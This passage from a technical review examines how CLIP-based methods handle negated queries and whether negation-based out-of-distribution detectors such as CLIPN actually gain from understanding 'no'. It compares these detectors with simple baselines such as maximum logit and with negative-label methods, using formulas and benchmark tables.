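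The language model that splits the query adds the most computation. The group used a 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on small parts of the COCO and VOC2007 data, and found that a 1.1-billion-parameter model offered a good balance of speed and accuracy.

### Reversing a score by rule

Alshehri and colleagues split the query too, but apply the logic to probabilities instead of vectors. In their method, LCSE (Logic-Constrained Score Editing), the language model GPT-4.1-mini lists the objects in the query, marks each as present or absent, and notes whether "and" or "or" joins them. Its instructions cover traps such as "no smoking sign", which asks for a sign. CLIP then measures the image's similarity $s$ to each object's name, and a formula converts it into a probability that the object is present:

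$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(s-\mu)}}, \qquad \mu = 0.22,\quad \beta = 30$$

An object that should be absent gets $1-p$ instead. For "and", the method combines the values with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any of them is low. The result, $p_{\text{logic}}$, then corrects CLIP's ordinary score for the whole query:

$$S = s_{\text{query}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\ln\frac{p_{\text{logic}}}{1-p_{\text{logic}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{plain}}}{1-p_{\text{plain}}}\right]$$

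Here $p_{\text{plain}}$ is the simple average of the probabilities before any reversal. Keeping the ordinary score preserves details such as setting and style, which a list of objects leaves out.

Alshehri's group tested this on 1,100 choices between two captions. In many of them, the captions name the same objects and differ only in their logic, such as "car or bicycle" and "car and bicycle". Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 85.5%, compared with 73.2% for NegationCLIP, the best fine-tuned model. Retrieval with ordinary COCO captions barely changed. Scoring takes about 4% longer if the object vectors are already stored, not counting the call to the language model. About 50 labelled images are enough to set $\mu$.

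### "A beach but no people"

The table applies SpaceVLM and LCSE to this query. The similarities in the first three columns of numbers are invented. For SpaceVLM, $t$ is 0.90 and the cosine between "a beach" and "people" is 0.75, which is also invented.

| Photo | "a beach" | "people" | Whole query, plain CLIP | SpaceVLM | LCSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty beach | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.295 | 0.324 |
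| Crowded beach | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.284 | 0.245 |
| Empty street | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.151 | 0.181 |

Plain CLIP ranks the crowded beach first because the query mentions people. SpaceVLM's formula weights "a beach" by 1.10 and "people" by −0.14, so the crowded beach scores $1.10 \times 0.29 - 0.14 \times 0.25 = 0.284$. The empty beach now ranks first, but the two would tie if the crowded photo's similarity to "a beach" were 0.01 higher.

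LCSE gives the crowded beach a probability of 0.89 for "beach" and 0.71 for "people". Because people should be absent, it replaces 0.71 with 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. The harmonic mean of 0.89 and 0.29 is 0.44, while the plain average of 0.89 and 0.71 is 0.80. The correction is −0.055, which lowers the score from 0.30 to 0.245. The same steps raise the empty beach's score by 0.054.

### Deleting the phrase

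Pokhrel and colleagues go furthest in avoiding negated text. Their method, NAES (Negation-Aware Evidence Scoring), uses a text model with about 2 million parameters, trained on 181,734 synthetic examples, to find the negated phrase in a caption. If the rest of the caption describes something, as in "a beach but no people", NAES deletes the phrase and matches "a beach" to the image. It then applies a modest correction for how strongly the image matches "people". NAES uses CLIP's similarity to a negated text only as a fallback, for example when a caption mentions only an absent object and that object isn't among the 80 kinds NAES can look up.

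If nothing is left after the deletion, as with "no people", the score is

$$S = 2c - e$$

where $e$ is the strongest match to the denied object in the whole image or any of 13 smaller crops, and $c$ is a fixed reference value. A match above $c$ gives a score below $c$, and the reverse. Another version compares the objects named in all the answer options, which helps with multiple-choice questions but isn't possible in retrieval.

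These are the results on NegBench with CLIP ViT-B/32. The last column is recall@5 for negated captions.

| Method | COCO questions | VOC2007 questions | COCO retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 39.3% | 38.7% | 47.9% |
| LCSE | 60.3% | 73.3% | 50.8% |
| SpaceVLM | 66.3% | 81.1% | 55.1% |
| NAES, each option on its own | 70.3% | 81.0% | 56.4% |
| NAES, options compared | 78.7% | 91.5% | – |

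All these methods beat the best fine-tuned models on the questions. In retrieval, however, most of NAES's gain comes from ignoring the unwanted object, not from rejecting images that contain it. When Pokhrel's group deleted the negated phrase and combined two prompt templates, the right COCO image came first for 31.7% of captions, up from 25.0%. Penalising the unwanted object added only 1.5 points more. On videos it added 0.2 points, which could be chance.

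Deleting the phrase can also make a false statement match the image. For a photo of a crowded beach, "a beach but no people" becomes "a beach", and the correction may be too small to offset the match. When the group replaced one wrong option in each COCO question with a false statement of this kind, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 60.0%.

NAES takes 4.6 times as long as CLIP to answer a question, mainly because it has to encode the crops, and 1.7 times as long to run a retrieval query.

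### For one class, "not" is a threshold

An OOD detector's basic query, whether a photo shows "not a dog", is simpler than the one about the beach. If "not a dog" means lying outside the dog region, the photo passes when its similarity to "dog" is below $t$. This is an ordinary similarity threshold, so it doesn't need the word "not".

The formulas $1-p$ and $2c-e$ each depend on a single measure of how much the photo looks like a dog, and fall as that measure rises. Each therefore reverses the measure's ranking of photos and separates dogs from other things exactly as well as the measure does. Pokhrel and colleagues acknowledge this for simple pairs of statements about whether an object is present. They note that when an object detector supplies the evidence, their method is equivalent to a threshold on the detector's confidence.

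LCSE is a slight exception because it keeps CLIP's score for the negated text. With one negated object, its formula simplifies to

$$S(\text{"no dog"}) = s_{\text{no}} - 2(s-\mu)$$

where $s$ is the similarity to "dog" and $s_{\text{no}}$ is the similarity to "no dog". This beats the score for "dog", which is just $s$, when

$$s < \mu + \frac{s_{\text{no}} - s}{2}$$

The negation word can affect the decision only through the last term. With the shifts that Alshehri's group measured for "not", described earlier, the word moves the threshold by only about 0.01 in the right direction. The value of $\mu$ matters much more. Lowering it from 0.22 to 0.18 reduced accuracy on negated captions from 88.0% to 58.3%.

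A threshold that rejects the wolf from the earlier example also rejects slightly less typical dogs, and labeling the rejected images "not a dog" does not reduce this overlap.

With many known classes, an image is OOD if it lies outside every region:

$$\max_c s_c < t$$

This is the raw maximum similarity, so applying "not" perfectly to each class gives a score that does worse than MCM, the standard baseline. Giving each class its own threshold might help, as it may in CLIPN, but that would be calibration rather than negation.

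Kim and colleagues point out that a fixed threshold is also weak because some images have a high similarity to almost every text, so the same value can mean different things for different images. SpaceVLM partly avoids this for queries such as "not a photo of a mountain" by comparing "A photo of a mountain" with the general text "This is a photo". MCM makes a similar adjustment by comparing the best class with the average class. In both cases the extra information comes from another plain text.

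This argument doesn't fully cover steering or CLIPGlasses, whose scores depend on the vector of the negated text. These methods could in principle tell a wolf from a dog even when both match "dog" equally well, but neither paper tests this.

### Images with several objects

Negation can add information when a query asks for one object and excludes another, as in "a beach with no people". A threshold on the "beach" score can't distinguish an empty beach from a crowded one. The detector also has to score the image for "people" and count that score against it, and only the "no" in the query indicates that it should.

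Kim's group compared two ways of handling queries such as "a car is present but no traffic light" on COCO-Confusion, where many images contain both the wanted and the unwanted object. An earlier method removes the traffic-light direction from the query's vector, so that a traffic light in an image has little effect on the image's score. The group's own method, KTN (Know-Thy-Not), also subtracts a penalty if the image matches "traffic light" well compared with "car". Mean average precision was 63.2% for plain CLIP, 73.2% with the direction removed, and 82.8% with the penalty as well.

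A detector would need this kind of query if one of its known classes were defined partly by absence, such as a parking space with no car in it, or if a photo of a dog beside a wolf should count as unfamiliar. That photo may match "dog" so well that any threshold on "dog" strict enough to reject it would also reject many ordinary dog photos. But to exclude the wolf, the user has to name it, or at least name "other animals", and an OOD detector is meant to work without a list of what might appear.

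These methods also depend on how well CLIP recognises the excluded object. A weak match to "people" may mean that the beach is empty, or that the only swimmer is too small for CLIP to detect. Alshehri and colleagues grouped their test examples by how reliably CLIP recognised the hardest object in each. LCSE was right 90.4% of the time when CLIP recognised all the objects well, and 76.0% when it recognised at least one poorly.

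Negated actions and attributes are even harder, because there may be no separate object to look for. For "a silver refrigerator that is not open", Pokhrel's group subtracted the similarity to "a silver refrigerator that is open" from the similarity to "a silver refrigerator". On NegRefCOCOg, where the model chooses between two objects of the same kind, this raised accuracy from 58.0% to 60.7% with one version of their text model and to 64.1% with another. The test has only 440 examples, so either gain could be due to chance.

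## Does better negation make a better detector?

If CLIPN works because its second encoder has learned what "no" means, models that handle negation better should also make better OOD detectors. Researchers could test this by using a negation-tuned model such as NegationCLIP to detect OOD images, or by running CLIPN, LSN and NegPrompt on negation benchmarks. Nobody seems to have published either test. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from comparisons with detectors that don't use negation.

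### Separate fields with separate tests

Research on negation rarely overlaps with research on OOD detection. Park and colleagues compared NegationCLIP with CoN-CLIP and an earlier model, CLIP-bnl, on negation benchmarks, ImageNet classification and COCO retrieval. Cai and colleagues compared TNG-CLIP with CLIP, NegCLIP, CoN-CLIP and the model tuned on NegBench's training data. *Not Just What's There* uses NegCLIP and CoN-CLIP to represent earlier work. None of these comparisons includes CLIPN, although it predates all three papers and also trains a text encoder on negated captions.

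The negation-tuned models would be easy to test as detectors. CoN-CLIP and NegationCLIP keep CLIP's image encoder, and so its image vectors. A researcher could put their text vectors for "a photo without a dog" into CLIPN's score and leave everything else unchanged. If understanding negation helps, NegationCLIP should reject more unfamiliar images than CLIP does. CoN-CLIP would be a useful contrast because it gives the negated captions for all objects nearly the same vector. If it did just as well as NegationCLIP, the text vectors would not need to distinguish which object is negated.

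The reverse test, which would measure how well the detectors handle negation, is harder to set up. CLIPN sends plain texts to one encoder and negated texts to the other, so it has no single vector for "a beach but no people". It could be tested on VALSE, which pairs a sentence stating that an object is present with one stating that it is absent. NegPrompt accepts any class name, so it could rank photos with and without a given object. LSN has negative prompts only for its training classes, so its test would have to use those.

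### Keeping, removing or replacing "without"

Even if better negation and better detection went together, something else could cause both, such as longer training. A more informative experiment would change only the text that CLIPN's second encoder receives:

| Second text for "dog" | Change | Conclusion if detection is equally good |
|---|---|---|
| "a photo without a dog" | none | – |
| "a photo of a dog" | negation removed | a second trained encoder helps without any negation |
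| "a photo beside a dog" | negation replaced | any consistent wording will do |
| "a photo without an object" | class name removed | one general rival text is enough |
| "a photo of an object" | both removed | neither the negation nor the name matters |

A fair comparison would keep the image encoder, training images, number of steps and scoring method the same. Each version would need its own training, because an encoder trained on "without" might do badly with "beside" only because the wording is new. Each version would also need several training runs, since CLIPN's own runs differ by up to 1.7 points of AUROC.

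Lee and colleagues studied something close to the last row. They gave CLIP a general text, such as "an unrelated object", alongside the class names. Subtracting an image's similarity to this text from its similarity to the best class separated ID and OOD images better than the best-class similarity alone. "Unrelated" has a negative prefix, but the phrase doesn't negate any class. They also found that the results depend heavily on prompt wording, much more than on image noise. The experiment should therefore try several phrasings for each row, or it might only measure which phrase happened to work best with CLIP.

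### Two encoders in one table

The best-known evidence for CLIPN is its lead over MCM, but the two results come from different versions of CLIP. Wang and colleagues copied MCM's scores from the paper that introduced it, which used OpenAI's CLIP. They ran CLIPN and the other baselines on a public version trained on LAION-2B, an open collection of about two billion captioned images.

Re-runs support this reading. Jiang and colleagues ran MCM on OpenAI's CLIP and got an average AUROC of 90.82% and an FPR95 of 43.93%, close to the original 90.77% and 42.74%.

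The choice of encoder can matter more than the choice of detector. Using the highest similarity to any class name as the score, Ming's group measured an FPR95 of 69.08% with OpenAI's encoder, and Wang's group measured 52.49% with the LAION-2B encoder. The groups may have worded their prompts differently, but the 16.6-point gap is larger than CLIPN's 11.64-point lead over MCM.

The lead may still be real. MCM might do better or worse on the LAION-2B encoder, since an encoder that works well with one score may not work well with another. The closest result in Wang's table is for the maximum softmax probability, which averages only 74.68% AUROC. It has the same formula as MCM but apparently uses CLIP's small temperature. Rerunning it with a temperature of 1 would give the missing MCM result.

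Later papers reprint these figures alongside results from other set-ups. ODIN, an older detector, averages 71.13% AUROC in Wang's table and 88.80% in the one by Li and colleagues, who developed NegPrompt. Jiang's group also lists 88.80% for a fine-tuned CLIP.

### CLIPN against simpler scores

Two simple scores make a fairer comparison because Wang's group ran them on CLIPN's own encoder. Maximum logit is the MaxLogit score described earlier, and energy is a smoothed version of it in which every class contributes a little:

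$$S_{\text{logit}} = \max_c \frac{s_c}{\tau}, \qquad S_{\text{energy}} = \ln\sum_c e^{s_c/\tau}$$

Neither score uses any text except the class names. The table compares maximum logit with CLIPN's better rule, agreeing-to-differ:

| Known classes | Unknown images | Image encoder | Maximum logit, AUROC / FPR95 | CLIPN, AUROC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | four usual collections | ViT-B/16 | 88.82% / 52.49% | 93.10% / 31.10% |
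| ImageNet-1K | four usual collections | ViT-B/32 | 85.59% / 63.32% | 90.53% / 40.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/32 | 85.20% / 57.58% | 88.06% / 47.99% |

CLIPN wins all three comparisons by a clear margin, and a difference in image encoders can't explain it. The second text encoder therefore adds something useful to the highest similarity, which could be an understanding of "no" or a separate threshold for each class name.

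On other tests, CLIPN loses to maximum logit. Li's group divided ImageNet into known and unknown classes in four ways:

- dogs against things that are not animals
- hunting dogs against other four-legged animals
- one mix of common classes against another
- the first 100 classes against the other 900

These are the averages over the four splits:

| Detector | Negative prompts | Training photos of known classes | AUROC | FPR95 |
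|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | no | none | 93.77% | 25.83% |
| CoOp | no | 16 per class | 93.99% | 24.14% |
| CLIPN | yes | none | 96.50% | 13.53% |
| Energy | no | none | 97.02% | 11.68% |
| Maximum logit | no | none | 97.06% | 11.55% |
| NegPrompt | yes | 16 per class | 97.96% | 8.18% |

CLIPN, which adds a "no" encoder, has a little over half the error rate of MCM, but maximum logit does slightly better than CLIPN without a second encoder or extra training. Most of CLIPN's advantage over MCM here therefore probably has little to do with negation. New detectors should be compared with both MCM and maximum logit, because which baseline is stronger depends on the class list and the encoder.

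Li's group calls these tests hard, but notes that they are generally easier than the full ImageNet-1K test because they have fewer known classes. The first split contains no look-alikes.

NegPrompt's FPR95 is 3.4 points lower than maximum logit's. About 85% of that lead comes from the split with common classes on both sides, described earlier. On the other three splits, the two methods are within about one point of each other. NegPrompt also learned from labelled photos, which maximum logit did not use. CoOp had the same number of photos as NegPrompt, but its results are so close to MCM's that Li's group probably scored it with MCM's softmax. Scoring CoOp's learned prompts with maximum logit would show how much the negative prompts add.

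### Thousands of nouns instead of one "not"

NegLabel, which uses about 10,000 nouns and adjectives as negative labels, reached an average AUROC of 94.21% and an FPR95 of 25.40% on the usual benchmark. Both figures are better than those Wang's group reported for CLIPN. With the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder, NegLabel's lead in FPR95 grows to 12 points. The size of the lead is uncertain because the two detectors again use different versions of CLIP.

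Jiang and colleagues explain the method with a simple count. Suppose that an ID image matches each of $M$ negative labels with probability $p_1$, an OOD image does so with a higher probability $p_2$, and the matches are independent. The average gap between the two counts is $M(p_2-p_1)$, while the random spread in each count is only

$$\sqrt{M\,p\,(1-p)}$$

With invented values of $p_1 = 0.010$ and $p_2 = 0.015$, 100 labels give average counts that differ by 0.5, with a spread of about 1, so the counts overlap almost completely. With 10,000 labels, the difference is 50 and the spread is 10 to 12, so the counts overlap very little, even though each noun is a very poor clue on its own.

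In practice the labels aren't independent, and a longer list contains more words that resemble the known classes. With 50,000 words the FPR95 rose to 31.67%.

The words hardly need to be chosen carefully. With 10,000 random words from WordNet, a large database of English words, the AUROC was 92.01% and the FPR95 was 34.69%, 9 points better than MCM's in the same paper. So a random vocabulary provides much of the improvement that CLIPN gets from a specially trained encoder.

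Prompt wording matters about as much as the choice of detector. NegLabel's best FPR95, 25.40%, came from the template "The nice dog." With "A photo of a dog." it was 36.78%, worse than CLIPN's 31.10%, and with "A dark photo of a dog." it was 54.00%. None of these templates contains a negation. Jiang's group compared them on the same four datasets it used for its main results, so the 25.40% is probably somewhat optimistic.

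### Re-running CLIPN on cleaner images

In *NegRefine*, Ansari, Wang and Xiong (2025) compared CLIPN with negative-label detectors on cleaner test images. They found that 26.2% of the images in SUN, one of the four usual collections, show an ImageNet-1K class. A flawless detector would therefore have an FPR95 of about 25% on SUN, worse than NegLabel's published 20.53%.

Three other collections replaced SUN, Places and Textures. OpenImage-O contains varied, manually checked photos. Clean contains the images that passed the manual check by Bitterwolf's group. NINCO has 5,879 checked images from 64 classes, and researchers usually count it as near-OOD.

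They also tested two successors to NegLabel. CSP, by Chen, Gao and Xu, adds phrases that combine an adjective with a general noun such as "creature" or "item". NegRefine, their own method, uses a language model to remove proper nouns and subtypes of known classes from CSP's list, and adjusts the score for images that match both a known class and a negative label.

| Detector | Uses negation | iNaturalist, FPR95 | OpenImage-O, FPR95 | Clean, FPR95 | NINCO, FPR95 | NINCO, AUROC |
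|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | no | 32.20% | 41.03% | 57.79% | 79.33% | 74.34% |
| CLIPN | yes | 19.11% | 30.36% | 41.56% | 66.51% | 78.72% |
| NegLabel | no | 1.91% | 28.62% | 41.22% | 68.70% | 77.30% |
| CSP | no | 1.54% | 28.94% | 38.75% | 68.65% | 77.88% |
| NegRefine | no | 1.47% | 23.85% | 33.18% | 61.96% | 81.92% |

Ansari and colleagues used the three newer models from CLIPN's code page. CLIPN does better in their tests than in its own paper, where its FPR95 on iNaturalist was 23.94%.

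NegLabel's lead over CLIPN comes entirely from iNaturalist. On the other three collections, the average FPR95 is 46.1% for CLIPN and 46.2% for NegLabel. The iNaturalist images all show plants, and NegLabel's word list includes many plant names, which probably explains its near-perfect result there.

A working "no" should help most on NINCO, because NegLabel may lack names for look-alikes. CLIPN does lead NegLabel there, but by only 2.2 points of FPR95, and its three models vary with a standard deviation of 1.8. CLIPN probably also uses a different image encoder from the other methods, since its trained models belong with the LAION-2B version of CLIP.

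NegRefine beats CLIPN on all four collections without using negation. Some of its gain comes from fixing mistakes in the word list. For instance, CLIP matches a photo of a daisy more closely to the negative label "blue-eyed african daisy" than to the known class "daisy", so CSP rejects the photo.

The rest comes from prompts that join two names with "and". For one photo of a bee on a flower, the similarity (multiplied by 100) is 30.2 to "bee", a known class, and 31.9 to "tickseed sunflower", a negative label. It rises to 34.4 for "bee and tickseed sunflower", so NegRefine treats "bee" as a real match. These prompts suit CLIP well because they only have to name visible things.

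A 2026 successor, *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, changes how the detector selects its negative labels. The new method beat NegLabel with every image encoder tested. With one alternative word list, it reduced the FPR95 on the usual benchmark from 48.06% to 42.78%. Both figures are far worse than NegLabel's result with WordNet, so the choice of word list still matters a lot.

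### Results that change in re-runs

The gains of LSN and NegPrompt have proved less stable than CLIPN's, since both fell behind CoOp in the re-run by Yu and colleagues described earlier. LSN may have had too few photos. But NegPrompt had as many per class as in its own paper, so the loss of its lead must have another cause, possibly a different encoder or different training settings.

NegPrompt seems to depend heavily on its image encoder. In one of Li's tables, switching from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50, an older type of image encoder, raises NegPrompt's FPR95 from 25.86% to 57.19%. The same change raises NegLabel's only from 25.40% to 30.70%.

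Results for negative-label methods can also change between papers. With 100 ImageNet classes as ID and ten others as OOD, Jiang's group reported an FPR95 of 40.20% for NegLabel. Ansari's group re-ran the test without the ID class "race car", because it contained some of the same images as the OOD class "sports car". This should have made the test easier, but NegLabel's FPR95 rose to 52.89%. NegRefine scored 40.99% in the same re-run, which is much better than NegLabel's score there but no better than NegLabel's original result.

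### Better detection without better negation

Larger image encoders improve detection even when they don't handle negation better. On NINCO, NegLabel's FPR95 falls from 71.45% with ViT-B/32 to 62.59% with the larger ViT-L/14. Yet Alhamoud and colleagues found that larger versions of CLIP are no better at NegBench's multiple-choice questions. For maximum logit, the simplest score, *ClusterMine* (2025) reports an FPR95 of 58.03% on NINCO with the even larger ViT-H, which is lower than NegRefine's FPR95 with ViT-B/16.

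A change in training data can make CLIP worse at negation but better at detection. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 got 38.7% of NegBench's VOC2007 questions right when Pokhrel and colleagues tested it, while the LAION-2B version got only 27.6%. But the LAION-2B version seems to be the better detector. With the highest class similarity as the score, its FPR95 on the usual benchmark is 63.32%, lower than the 69.08% of OpenAI's ViT-B/16, which is a stronger model than OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

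These detectors never use negated text, so we have no reason to expect their results to follow the negation scores. The comparisons show only that a higher AUROC doesn't by itself indicate better negation, and better negation might still help CLIPN.

### Drawings, cars and satellite photos

There are few results on specialised images. Jiang's group used sketches of the ImageNet classes as ID images, and MCM's average FPR95 rose to 70.13%, while NegLabel's was 27.42%. They suggest that NegLabel performs better because it adds up the evidence for all the known classes, so it matters less if CLIP confuses one class with another.

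NegLabel, CSP and NegRefine detected unknown images almost perfectly when the known classes were all cars, all birds, all pets or all foods. But the unknown images were the usual plants, scenes and textures, which are easy to tell from cars. A harder test would use car models missing from the list of known classes.

On the satellite photos described earlier, NegLabel did worse than MCM, and the test did not include CLIPN. Medical scans would be a good test of CLIPN, because an unfamiliar scan may closely resemble the known ones and a list of everyday nouns may contain few useful negative labels.
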